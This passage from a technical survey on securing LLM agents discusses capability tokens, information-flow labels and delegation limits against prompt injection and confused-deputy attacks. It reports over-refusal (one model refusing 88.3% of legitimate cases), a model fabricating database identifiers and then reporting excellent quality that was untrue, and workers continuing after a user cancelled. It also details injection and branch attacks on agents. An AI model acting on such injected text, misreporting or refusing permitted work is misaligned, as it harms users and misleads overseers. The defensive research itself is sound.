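*CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether models send login credentials only to authorised destinations, and every model leaked some. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2% of cases when it had instructions to log in. In a more autonomous setting, the rate fell to 1.8%, but the model refused 88.3% of legitimate cases, up from 6.6%. Refusing that often would make an assistant nearly useless for work that requires a login.

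Models also invent identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent that analysed manufacturing data with tools that accepted any text as an argument. Asked about faults at a bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier, the database found no matching rows, and the agent reported excellent quality, although the station had the highest fault rate on the line that week. In 72 tool calls of this type, the model, Qwen3-32B, fabricated 43% of the identifiers.

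A model is very unlikely to guess a long random token, but it could easily make up a number that matches a real salary record. If each session has its own table of handles, an invented handle either fails or refers to another record that the user is allowed to read. The assistant could still give Lee the wrong employee's salary, so the runtime should return the employee's name with each figure.

Several companies already keep tokens outside the model's reach. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes running the code that Claude writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to stored credentials. A separate proxy fetches the credential for each external service and makes the call. Anthropic considered relying only on tokens with narrow permissions, but decided this assumed too much about what an increasingly capable model cannot do with them. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai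 describe a similar sandbox at Cloudflare with no internet connection. The code receives live objects through which it can call the services it may use, and a supervisor outside the sandbox adds the access tokens to each request.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested their own company's credential vault with 16 checks, such as searching the sandbox for the key and calling unrelated websites to see whether they received it. The vault passed every check, but a vault alone would not stop Dana. As the researchers point out, hiding a token does not reduce its permissions, so a valid token with write permission can still be used to write.

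### AgentCap

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a separate capability for each authorised tool call. The model proposes a call and states its purpose, chosen from a fixed list. A policy engine, which runs outside the model and follows rules that the operator has written, issues a capability only if all these conditions hold:

1. The system has not confined the agent to a sandbox after earlier suspicious behaviour.
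2. The tool appears in the operator's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, do not come solely from untrusted material.
4. The policy permits the stated purpose for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent already holds any capabilities that the policy requires first.
7. The new capability would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to sensitive data together with a way to send it out.

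The resulting capability is a digitally signed token. It names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. It also records the trust score, the policy's requirements and the log entry for the decision. In a sample banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds, permits one call, and requires the agent to hold a capability to check the balance.

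A gateway in front of the tool then verifies the capability's signature, expiry time and remaining calls. It also confirms that nobody has revoked the capability, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the action and resource it permits match the call. Issuing and verifying a capability each took a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds, so capabilities add little delay.

The trust score may be a bigger practical problem. It starts at 0.8, each refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the remaining gap to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal would lower the score from its starting value to 0.56 and block payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions. An operator could choose less strict settings, but one malformed request should not stop an honest agent from paying bills for the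 rest of the day.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap against injected instructions on two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo (949 attacks) and InjecAgent (1,054 attacks). They ran each test with and without AgentCap on GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. The last column gives the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Test and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Loss of completed tasks |
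|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either targeted only the text of the agent's answer or exploited arguments and data fields that the policy did not protect. In smaller tests, AgentCap also blocked every attempt to widen a delegated capability or use one in another session.

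On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentCap let through about as many attacks as Progent, in which a model writes a policy for each task, but the agent completed 74.88% of its tasks under attack with AgentCap and 59.64% with Progent. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap because its creators wrote the policies after reading the descriptions of the tests' user tasks, while Progent's model had to write its policies as the tasks arrived. The AgentCap policies were final before the tests began and contained no rules against particular attacks, but an operator who can't read users' requests in advance would probably write less accurate ones. Each result comes from a single run.

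Like Progent, AgentCap treats the user's own request as trusted, so these tests do not cover Dana's request. AgentCap ties its tokens to an agent and a session, so its policy engine would stop Dana only if it also checked her permissions before issuing a token.

AgentCap's tokens resemble keys more than object references, in the terms used by Miller and colleagues. The model names the tool and its arguments in text, and the policy engine then decides whether to add authority. With object references, a customer who lacked a reference to BILL could not have passed one to Hardy's compiler. An agent under AgentCap can name anything, so its safety depends on the rules the engine applies to the name.

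### Services that expect accounts and names

Most existing services identify callers by account and resources by name. Habitat Chronicles suggests putting a wrapper around such a service that uses the service's ordinary account and hands out narrower references, for example to one folder or for reading only. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) notes that the layer in front of the service must be able to validate the capability, and the tools behind it must use only system functions that respect capabilities.

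Like a grant, a wrapper protects nothing if the agent has another route to the same data, such as a database password stored on a computer where it can run commands. Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of a system, and he warned that some systems that added them to traditional mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Few companies will replace their personnel database for an assistant, so most will need wrappers and will have to close the other routes.

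### Choosing which references to hand over

Ordinary software can sometimes infer the right reference from what the user does. Habitat Chronicles gives the example of opening a document in Microsoft Word. The operating system could open the file the user picks from a dialog box and give Word access to only that file. The user would notice no difference and would not have to answer an extra security question.

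Lee could select salary records in the same way, but people use assistants largely to avoid such steps. If Lee types "check the pay of my two newest people", some program has to work out which records that means. A model could choose two of Lee's nine references, and even a wrong choice would be a record Lee may read. Giving the assistant all nine is simpler, but a hidden instruction in a document could then cause it to misuse more of them.

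Zhang (2026) also points out in *Agent libOS* that a capability shows that an agent may use a resource, not that using it fits the current task. Zhang's system therefore lets the operator set a separate limit for the task, and an action must satisfy both the capability and the limit. A person's approval cannot replace a missing capability, so Lee could not give the assistant access to a tenth record by clicking "allow".

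### Open-ended tasks

An agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. This is easy to handle when the agent creates the resource itself. Agent libOS can give an agent a reference to an object it creates, so the assistant could draft and revise a pay report even if nobody had listed the file beforehand.

Existing resources are harder to handle. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studied coding agents that start with a few files and can request more. In one task, an agent changes `api.py` and then finds that it must also edit `serialization.py`. It submits a request, and fixed code checks the request against a contract written for the task. If the contract allows the file, the agent receives a handle that stops working when the tests pass, not when the model says it has finished.

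In repeated runs of 37 tasks, agents limited to their initial files succeeded 21% of the time. Agents that could request more succeeded 87% of the time and never left the scope of their contracts. Agents with broad access succeeded 97% of the time but went out of scope in 8% of runs. The system also refused to let an agent reuse a file after the agent's reason for access had passed in all ten runs that tested this, while a version without revocation allowed it in all ten.

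The agents didn't know at the start that they would need the extra files, but whoever wrote the contracts did. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long such contracts take to write. If a contract omits a necessary file, the task is left unfinished. For Lee's pay review, the grant service could supply references to any of the nine records on request. The comparison with similar jobs needs information beyond those nine, so someone in the personnel department would have to handle that request and could provide a reference to a suitable average instead of the individual salaries.

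## Attacks that capabilities do not stop, and tracking where data came from

Capabilities control which files a requester can hand to a deputy, but not what the deputy writes to files it already holds. A requester can often influence those writes, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that some confused deputy attacks get through a capability system for this reason. Their proof needed an exact definition of the attack, which they believe was the first.

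### Defining freedom from confused deputy attacks

The definition covers changes to protected data, but not disclosure. An adversary runs some code with its own permissions, and the rest of the system then runs as usual. The system is free of confused deputy attacks if, for each protected resource, the adversary either cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly, without a deputy.

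Let $F_c(r)$ be the final value of resource $r$ when the adversary runs code $c$ as part of the system. Let $D_c(r)$ be the final value when the adversary runs $c$ alone, with only its own permissions. Then for every $c$ and every protected $r$,

$$\big(\forall c':\ F_{c'}(r) = F_c(r)\big) \quad\text{or}\quad \big(\exists c'':\ D_{c''}(r) = F_c(r)\big),$$

where only runs that finish count.

Hardy's compiler fails this test. In the version that Rajani and colleagues analyse, it writes the compiled program to whichever file the customer names. A customer who names BILL can change its contents by submitting a different program, even though the customer could not have written either version to BILL directly. With capabilities, the compiler passes because customers can only supply a reference to a file they could already overwrite.

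### Three attacks that survive

Suppose the company also lets the assistant set bonuses. Dana cannot change her bonus, but she can edit her self-assessment form, which the assistant reads.

In the simplest attack that capabilities do not stop, the deputy reads a value from a place the adversary can write to and copies it into a protected place. If the assistant copies the "proposed bonus" from Dana's form into her bonus field, Dana has set her own bonus. The assistant used its own capability for the correct field, and Dana never named the field. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes a visitor's text into a protected database.

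The adversary's data can also determine which branch of the deputy's code runs. In their example, the deputy writes 41 if the adversary's value is true and 42 if it is false. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, so the adversary's data is never written to the protected place. Similarly, the assistant might have instructions to pay Dana a bonus of 1,000 if the form says she met her targets, and 500 if it doesn't. Dana can then choose the amount by ticking a box. This matters a great deal for language models because they choose most of their tool calls after reading whatever is in the context.

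In the remaining attack, a dangerous reference is already stored where the deputy will read it. Suppose the payroll run left a handle for Dana's bonus field in a shared task list, under an entry called "output". Dana's own session cannot use that handle. But if she asks the assistant to save a number to "output", and the assistant uses the handle with its own authority, it will write that number into her bonus field.

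Rajani and colleagues distinguish explicit designation, where the adversary supplies the reference, from implicit designation, where the deputy already has the reference and the adversary influences what happens to it. Capabilities stop only explicit designation attacks. Copied values and branches involve implicit designation, which answers the possible objection that they are not really confused deputy attacks because the assistant used the right authority on the right field and merely trusted a bad input. The label hardly matters to the company, because in each case Dana gets a bonus that she had no permission to set.

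### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities do prevent every attack if neither the system's initial memory nor the code of any privileged program contains a dangerous reference. A reference is dangerous if it allows writing to a protected resource that the adversary cannot write to.

The proof starts from the only three ways a privileged program can obtain a dangerous reference: its programmer wrote one into the code, it reads one from memory, or the adversary passes it one. The conditions rule out the first two, and the capability system prevents the adversary from passing a reference the adversary isn't allowed to use. The program therefore never writes to anything the adversary couldn't write to directly.

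Such a program can do little of a deputy's work. Hardy's compiler needs a reference to STAT to do its job, and the assistant needs one to the bonus field. The conditions even exclude a program that always writes the number 1 to a protected place, although no adversary can influence what it writes. Rajani and colleagues say the restrictions make their small programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. The safety of real deputies therefore depends on what their own code does with the requester's data.

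### Endorsed actions

Some influence is intended. If a compiler charges by the size of the source program, every customer affects the billing file, so a ban on all influence would forbid billing. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a step as "endorsed", meaning that the deputy knowingly acts on someone else's behalf in that step. The definition then applies only to the stretches between endorsed steps. If the billing step is endorsed, the attack through the output file still counts as an attack, because the step that writes the output is not endorsed.

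Endorsement formally accounts for a service's legitimate use of its own authority, but it only records the decision to allow that use and does not test whether the decision was sound. If the company endorsed the step that copies Dana's proposed bonus, the system would satisfy the definition even though Dana would still set her own bonus. Someone has to make sure that an endorsed step allows only acceptable results, for example by capping the amount.

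### Labels on every value

As an alternative to capabilities, Rajani and colleagues add provenance tracking to ordinary access control. Every value carries a label showing the least trusted principal whose data went into it. Before each write, the system compares the labels with the owner of the destination, $O(r)$. If $\ell_v$ is the label of the value, $\ell_r$ is the label of the reference and $\sqcap$ selects the lower level of trust, the write may proceed only if

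$$\ell_r \sqcap \ell_v \geq O(r).$$

The number from Dana's form carries Dana's label, so it cannot enter the bonus field. A handle from a list that Dana can edit carries her label too, which stops the attack through "output".

This rule tracks copies only, so it misses the ticked box: neither 1,000 nor 500 came from Dana. To catch branches, the system keeps another label, $pc$, for the decisions that led to the current step. When the program enters a branch, $pc$ drops to the trust level of the data that decided it, and it returns to its old level when the branch ends. The rule becomes

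$$\ell_r \sqcap \ell_v \sqcap pc \geq O(r).$$

Endorsed steps skip these comparisons but still need permission to write. Rajani and colleagues prove that tracking branches as well as copies prevents all confused deputy attacks in any program, apart from influence the programmer has endorsed. Tracking copies alone takes much less computation, but its proof requires conditions only slightly weaker than those for capabilities. The table gives their verdicts on six of their examples. "No guarantee" means that the example does not meet the proof's conditions.

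| Example | Access control | Capabilities | Copies tracked | Copies and branches tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: caller names the protected file | Allowed | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attack: deputy copies the adversary's value | Allowed | No guarantee | Stopped | Stopped |
| Attack: adversary's data decides a branch | Allowed | No guarantee | No guarantee | Stopped |
| Attack: dangerous reference already in place | Allowed | No guarantee | Stopped | Stopped |
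| Harmless: program always writes the same number | Allowed | No guarantee | No guarantee | Allowed |
| Harmless: less trusted data decides a branch, with no adversary present | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

The last row shows the price of tracking branches. The system cannot tell harmless influence from harmful influence, so it stops both.

### How CaMeL applies this to agents

These rules need a program whose copies and branches are visible, and a language model's reasoning doesn't show them. To get such a program, Google DeepMind's CaMeL system has the model write its plan as code before it reads anything untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a "privileged" model turns the user's request into a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. When the plan needs information from untrusted text,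 the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address.

The interpreter labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities, but they describe data and do not grant access. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

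Suppose Lee asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in the company's general channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. Nikolaou and colleagues give a plan of this kind, here slightly shortened:

```python
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant(f"Extract Bob's email from: {messages}", EmailAddress)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The request then runs as follows:

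1. The interpreter reads the channel and labels the messages as untrusted, because many people can write there.
2. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address, which keeps the untrusted label.
3. The policy for sending messages examines the recipient. Nikolaou and colleagues' sample policy forbids recipients from untrusted sources, so the interpreter refuses the call.

If an attacker has written "send the salary records to this address" in the channel, the instruction has no effect, because the quarantined model can only return an address and no line of the plan opens a salary record. If the attacker instead writes "Bob's new address is" followed by their own address, the plan would send the message there if the policy didn't stop it. The policy also blocks Bob's real address, which came from the same channel, so Lee would have to type the address or approve it.

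The reader labels help prevent improper disclosure, which the definition by Rajani and colleagues leaves out. If Lee asks the assistant to post a summary of nine salaries in the channel shared with Dana, the summary's label limits it to people who may read all nine records. Dana may read none of them, so a policy can block the post.

### What CaMeL's protection costs

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which pairs each of 16 user tasks with nine attacks. They found that 97 of the 144 pairs involve a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain. Fixing the plan in advance should defeat those attacks without any labels. In the other 47 pairs, the attack could succeed within a legitimate plan, as with Bob's address, so the policies have to stop it.

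With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But it completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. Many of the tasks require an action based on untrusted data, such as paying a bill that arrives as a file.

With the policies off, two attacks succeeded even among the 97 pairs that the fixed plan should have covered. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a plan that looped through the instructions and had a branch for every tool. This allowed a branch attack, in which whoever wrote the file chose the tool calls even though the plan was fixed in advance.

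CaMeL tracks branches, but Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. It raises a variable's label only on the branch the program takes, so an assignment the program skips can reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop outside the tracked program. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal that secret one bit at a time.

In another rerun, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single model. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for an undefended agent, and used more than three times as much text per task. Much of the loss came from the models' poor programming. With eight of the models, more than 15% of the plans would not run, so these figures probably understate what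 CaMeL can do with a stronger model.

Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, does not need a plan written in code. The model commits to its write actions before it reads any tool result, and fixed code allows a write only if its recipient, amount or object appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 attempts, and CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks using less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL. For Lee's message to Bob, CapLite would stop and ask Lee to confirm the address. It does not restrict the text of a message, so an injected instruction could still change what Bob reads.

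### FIDES and its successors

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model plan step by step. When a tool returns data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also open the variable, but the whole conversation then counts as untrusted, and the policies block consequential actions such as payments.

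FIDES can also treat short answers differently. If the agent only needs to know whether an email asks for a meeting, the quarantined model can be limited to "yes" or "no". An attacker may control the answer, but a policy may accept it because a single bit cannot contain an instruction. A single bit can still be enough to cause harm, as it would be in Dana's case, because the ticked box is itself a yes-or-no answer.

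To protect confidential data, FIDES tracks where the data is copied but not how it affects which branch the agent takes, so an observer might infer something confidential from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose this design because full tracking would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

In tests by FIDES's developers using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policies, and none against FIDES with policies. These counts exclude cases that AgentDojo had scored wrongly. When there were no attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four AgentDojo settings, and FIDES with policies completed 50%. The ordinary agent completed only 42% under the same policies, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss.

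Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built on FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it can avoid plans that would fail. Their agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to endorse data. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten tool calls. Prudentia improved task completion without human help by up to 9% and needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES. However, if the email also contains a hidden eleventh job that the user doesn't notice, endorsing the email endorses that job too.

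SPA (Girrens and Wang, 2026), by contrast, tracks branches strictly. Its model writes a complete plan, and fixed code checks every possible flow before any tool runs. With these flow checks off, only four of 949 attacks succeeded, so planning first provided nearly all the protection in this benchmark. Turning the checks on stopped those four but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half of all plans, usually because a plan passed an untrusted tool result as an argument to a more sensitive tool.

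| System and models | Successful attacks, checks on | Ordinary tasks completed, checks on | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, two models, banking only | 0% | 37.5% | About twice as many with policies off |
| CaMeL, 15 open-weight models | 0.14% | 24.9% | 59.4% for an undefended agent |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 0% | 50% | 84% for an undefended agent |
| SPA, GPT-5.4-nano | 0% | 29.0% | 53.0% with flow checks off |

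The rows differ in models, tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. But they all show that strict checks stop almost all attacks and make the agent much less useful.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, lets the plan endorse particular data before the agent reads it. It completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Provenance cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file, because both have the same source.

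Like Progent and AgentCap, all of these systems trust the user's request. If Dana asks for everyone's salary, the system faithfully plans to read 400 records and show them to her. Reader labels could prevent this disclosure, but only if the system also checks what it shows the user. FIDES, as tested, treats replies to the user as harmless. SPA treats the display as a destination with its own policy and replaces forbidden items with a redaction mark. An operator who tied that policy to Dana's permissions would prevent the disclosure, even when the assistant answers from a summary left over from the payroll run.

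### Whether holding a token is enough

Labels follow data, but Gallo proposes following authority, because possessing a token does not show that the current request was entitled to it. The assistant might read Lee's salary record at night for the payroll and again in the morning because Dana asked. The program, credential and record are the same both times, so a check based only on those three things must give the same result, although only one reading is proper.

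Gallo derives from this that a system cannot at once have checks that ignore what caused an action, deputies that hold their own authority alongside their users', and safety from confused deputies. Since deputies need their own authority, Gallo concludes that the checks must take the cause into account. Under "Proof-of-Continuity", every step must carry evidence that the previous step caused it, and may use only authority that was present in the original request.

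Original authority here means what the requester may cause, which can include actions the requester may not perform directly. For example, a customer cannot move money between banks but may have a payment service do so. The rule does not apply when the compiler records statistics, because the compiler starts that action itself.

The trade-off is sound, but it proves less than it seems to because Gallo counts any check that distinguishes the two readings as a form of continuity, including one-time numbers and tokens tied to a particular context. A token that names both Dana and the assistant already supplies much of what is missing if the database checks Dana's permissions. Gallo also concedes that capabilities prevent the confused deputy within a single step. The proposal adds a way to keep the link to the original request over many steps, when nobody knows in advance which program will perform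 the next one.

Producing the evidence is the harder problem. Gallo assumes that nobody can forge it and leaves others to work out how to produce it. He acknowledges that an agent under outside influence could present an action as its own when a request caused it. For example, the assistant could read all 400 records "for the payroll" when Dana's message was the real cause. A programmer can decide in advance which of a compiler's writes belong to whom, but when a language model has a payroll instruction and Dana's message in the same context, the logs may not show which one caused the read.

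Proof-of-Continuity also does not prevent the copied bonus. If the payroll job starts under the company's authority, reads Dana's form and writes her proposed figure into the bonus field, every step continues a chain that was entitled to set bonuses. The check passes even though the figure came from Dana. A company that wants to guard against both misused authority and untrusted data would need provenance labels as well.

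### When a model has read mixed sources

Every system that labels data has difficulty at the point where a language model reads several sources and writes something new. In an ordinary program, an interpreter can see which values went into a sum. Nobody can reliably say which sentences in a model's context influenced its answer, so Costa and colleagues give the answer the combined labels of everything the model read. If the inputs have labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the output gets

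$$\ell_{out} = \ell_1 \sqcup \ell_2 \sqcup \dots \sqcup \ell_n,$$

where $\sqcup$ keeps the strictest limit on readers and the lowest level of trust.

Suppose Lee asks for a pay recommendation, and the model reads nine salary records and a public web page. The recommendation is as confidential as the salaries and as untrustworthy as the web page, even if the model ignored the page. Lee may read it, but the assistant may not post it publicly or use it to set anyone's pay. Passing the text through a quarantined model does not help. Girrens and Wang point out that a summary of an untrusted email is still untrusted, since otherwise an attacker could get an instruction trusted by having it summarised.

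The labels also spread through ordinary work. An assistant that keeps one long conversation collects labels from more sources with every task, until its output is too confidential to show most people and too untrusted to act on. Reading each source in a separate model call slows this down, which is the main benefit of a quarantined model. But many useful requests, such as comparing an applicant's CV with current salaries, require one model call to read several sources together.

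Researchers have tried to reduce the number of labels by estimating what influenced an answer. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that finds the messages that mattered and has the model answer again with only those in its context, so the new answer can safely carry fewer labels. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises FIDES for treating any path from a source to an action as strong evidence of influence, and offers a tool that looks for influence in the meaning of the text and in the agent's decisions. Such estimates could restore some of the lost usefulness. But if code relies on them to remove labels, an attacker only has to influence the model in a way that the estimate misses.

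The company's average salary has the same problem. It is calculated from 400 records, so the rule lets only someone who may read all 400 see it. To give it to Dana, the company must decide that this result is safe to release and deliberately lower its label. Labels show where such a decision is needed, but a person who understands the data has to make it.

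## Keeping limits intact when agents delegate to other agents

A limit on one agent can disappear when that agent passes work to another. Operators often divide work this way. An orchestrator, the agent that takes the user's request, splits the task and hands parts of it to sub-agents, which may have their own instructions, tools and credentials. Surapani and colleagues trace an example with invoices:

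1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance agent without the read-only limit.
5. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The service knows which agent called it, but it cannot tell that a stranger's email caused the call or that the user had allowed only reading.

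The email prompted the payment, but the limit disappeared in step 4. That can happen without an attack, because orchestrators usually describe a subtask in a few sentences and can omit a restriction as easily as any other detail.

A limit can also fail when no agent passes on a permission. Suppose the company has a calendar agent with no access to salaries. Dana asks it what everyone earns, and it forwards her question to the salary assistant, which trusts other company agents and answers from all 400 records. A check that compares one grant with the next would miss this, because no permission was granted. Android apps could get around their permissions in the same way, by sending a request to an app that had more of them.

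Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has software outside the model calculate what each agent in a chain may do. If $S(p_{i-1})$ is the scope of the agent that passes on the work and $S_{role}(p_i)$ is what the next agent's role allows, the next agent works with

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{role}(p_i),$$

where $\sqcap$ keeps only the resources and actions that both sides allow and every prohibition that either side imposes. The finance agent's right to make payments then doesn't count for a task that started as read-only. The rule also stops Dana's question, but it is stricter than it needs to be. The calendar agent may read no salaries, so Dana would not get even her own record through it unless the company gave the calendar agent salary access too.

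### Macaroons

Putting a limit in the credential itself is safer than describing it in a sentence. In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons, which are tokens whose holder can add restrictions, called caveats, but cannot remove any. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but without it nobody can in practice produce the right code for a new text or work out the key from the code.

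Suppose Lee's pay review covers nine records, and the assistant wants a sub-agent to compare only two of them:

1. The salary database has a root secret $k$ that it shares with nobody. It chooses an identifier for the token, $id$, and computes a first code from the two.
2. It adds the caveat $c_1$, "only Lee's nine records", and computes a new code with the first code as the key. The assistant receives $id$, $c_1$ and the new code.
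3. The assistant adds $c_2$, "only records 4 and 7", and computes another code, this time with the code it received as the key. It gives the sub-agent $id$, both caveats and the latest code, and keeps the earlier code to itself.
4. The sub-agent presents the token and asks for record 4. The database starts again from $k$, recomputes every code and compares the last one with the code in the token. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies both caveats.

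With $m_i$ for the code after $i$ caveats, the construction is

$$m_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, id), \qquad m_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(m_{i-1}, c_i),$$

where HMAC is a standard keyed hash. To remove $c_2$, the sub-agent would have to present $m_1$, which it never received and cannot calculate from $m_2$. Changing "4 and 7" to "4, 7 and 8" would also require $m_1$. The sub-agent can add a caveat that reads "all 400 records", with a perfectly valid code, but it gains nothing. The database requires every caveat to hold at once, so the token still opens two records.

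The assistant can narrow the token without contacting the database, which is convenient if it creates many short-lived sub-agents. But as Surapani and colleagues point out, a caveat is useful only if the service checking it can interpret it. The database can test "only records 4 and 7" but has no obvious way to test "only for the pay review". It should refuse a token with a caveat it does not understand.

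Macaroons also suit a single service better than a group of services. A service needs the root secret to check a macaroon, and anyone with the root secret can issue new ones. If an accounting firm's server had to check macaroons from the salary database, the firm could also create macaroons for all 400 records.

### Public-key tokens

Biscuit, a later design, avoids this with public-key signatures, in which a private key signs and a matching public key only verifies. The issuer signs the token's first block, which includes a public key for the next block, and gives the holder the matching private key. To narrow the token, the holder writes a block with further restrictions and a new public key, signs it with the private key it received, and passes the token on with the new private key. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain, so the accounting firm could verify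 tokens without being able to issue them.

The tokens grow with each step. *AIP* (2026), which uses Biscuit for chains of agents, measured 340 to 380 bytes per block. Biscuit's restrictions are rules in Datalog, a logical query language, so every service that accepts the tokens must run software to evaluate them.

Signing the record of a delegation chain doesn't by itself limit what each agent may do. *HDP* (2026) describes a protocol for recording which human started a task and which agents passed it along. Each new signature covers all earlier steps, so nobody can alter or insert a step unnoticed. A verifier checks seven things, including the signatures, the expiry time and the number of steps, but it never compares an agent's permissions with those of the agent before it. If an orchestrator gave a finance agent too much access, the chain would record the mistake but still be valid.

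The checks take very little time. cA2A, a design by Poddar, Fulkerson and Siddique, adds narrowing credentials to Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google announced in 2025 for agents to send each other tasks. According to Wei and Xiong, its technical report describes checks on 5,400 generated delegation chains, in which verification took about 0.22 milliseconds per step. The system also rejected chains that were replayed or assembled from pieces of other chains. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) reports a median of 5.1 milliseconds for all local security processing, including signing, and 13.2 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. Its messages were 3,870 bytes long, including 977 bytes for the signatures on each request. These figures cover different work on different machines, so they do not show which design is faster. In AIP's test with a real model, the protocol added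 2.35 milliseconds to a run of nearly three seconds.

### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, keep the limits in a table outside the agents instead of in a token that travels between them. Every tool call, message, memory write and delegation has to go through a monitor made of fixed code. Each grant in the table names its holder and a purpose $p$. It also lists the labels $L$ of the data that the holder may move, the permitted operations $O$ and the permitted destinations $S$, and it sets the number of further delegations $d$. An agent may create a child grant, marked here with a prime, only if

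$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d.$$

The child grant's purpose must be the same as the parent's or a part of it, such as `contract.summarize/format` within `contract.summarize`. The parent grant must also be active and have at least one delegation left.

In the invoice example, the orchestrator's grant would let it read, summarise and reply to the user. It could not give the finance agent permission to pay, because its own grant doesn't include that operation. If the finance agent proposed a payment under the narrower grant, the monitor would refuse the call. But the finance agent may well have its own account with the payment service, because paying invoices is its job. The monitor then has to identify this payment as part of the summary task rather than the agent's ordinary work.

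Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on five office workflows, such as summarising a contract. They placed hostile instructions in tool results, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions told an agent to send data outside, create a child grant wider than its own, or carry on after the user had cancelled the task. The monitor blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. The researchers treat this only as a check that the program follows its rules, since any correct implementation would get the same score.

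The more informative tests used language models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor stopped every one. These are small, old models, and stronger ones might propose fewer such actions, but the monitor's decision does not depend on the model. In longer conversations, where Qwen could revise its plan after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. The agents completed every legitimate task.

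All nine leaks came from the code-review workflow, in which an agent posts comments that outsiders can read. An agent with permission to post there can include a secret in its comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any check that ignores content must give the same answer for a harmless comment and one containing a secret when the agent, purpose, labels, operation and destination are the same. A filter that searched outgoing text for the secret stopped all leaks, but it also blocked so much legitimate work that agents completed only 20% of their ordinary tasks.

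When an attacker stayed largely within the granted authority, DelegateGuard and a plain list of permitted destinations each let through three of 26 attacks. In ten further cases, the list allowed actions that DelegateGuard blocked. In five of these, a worker carried on after the user had cancelled, and in the other five it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination.

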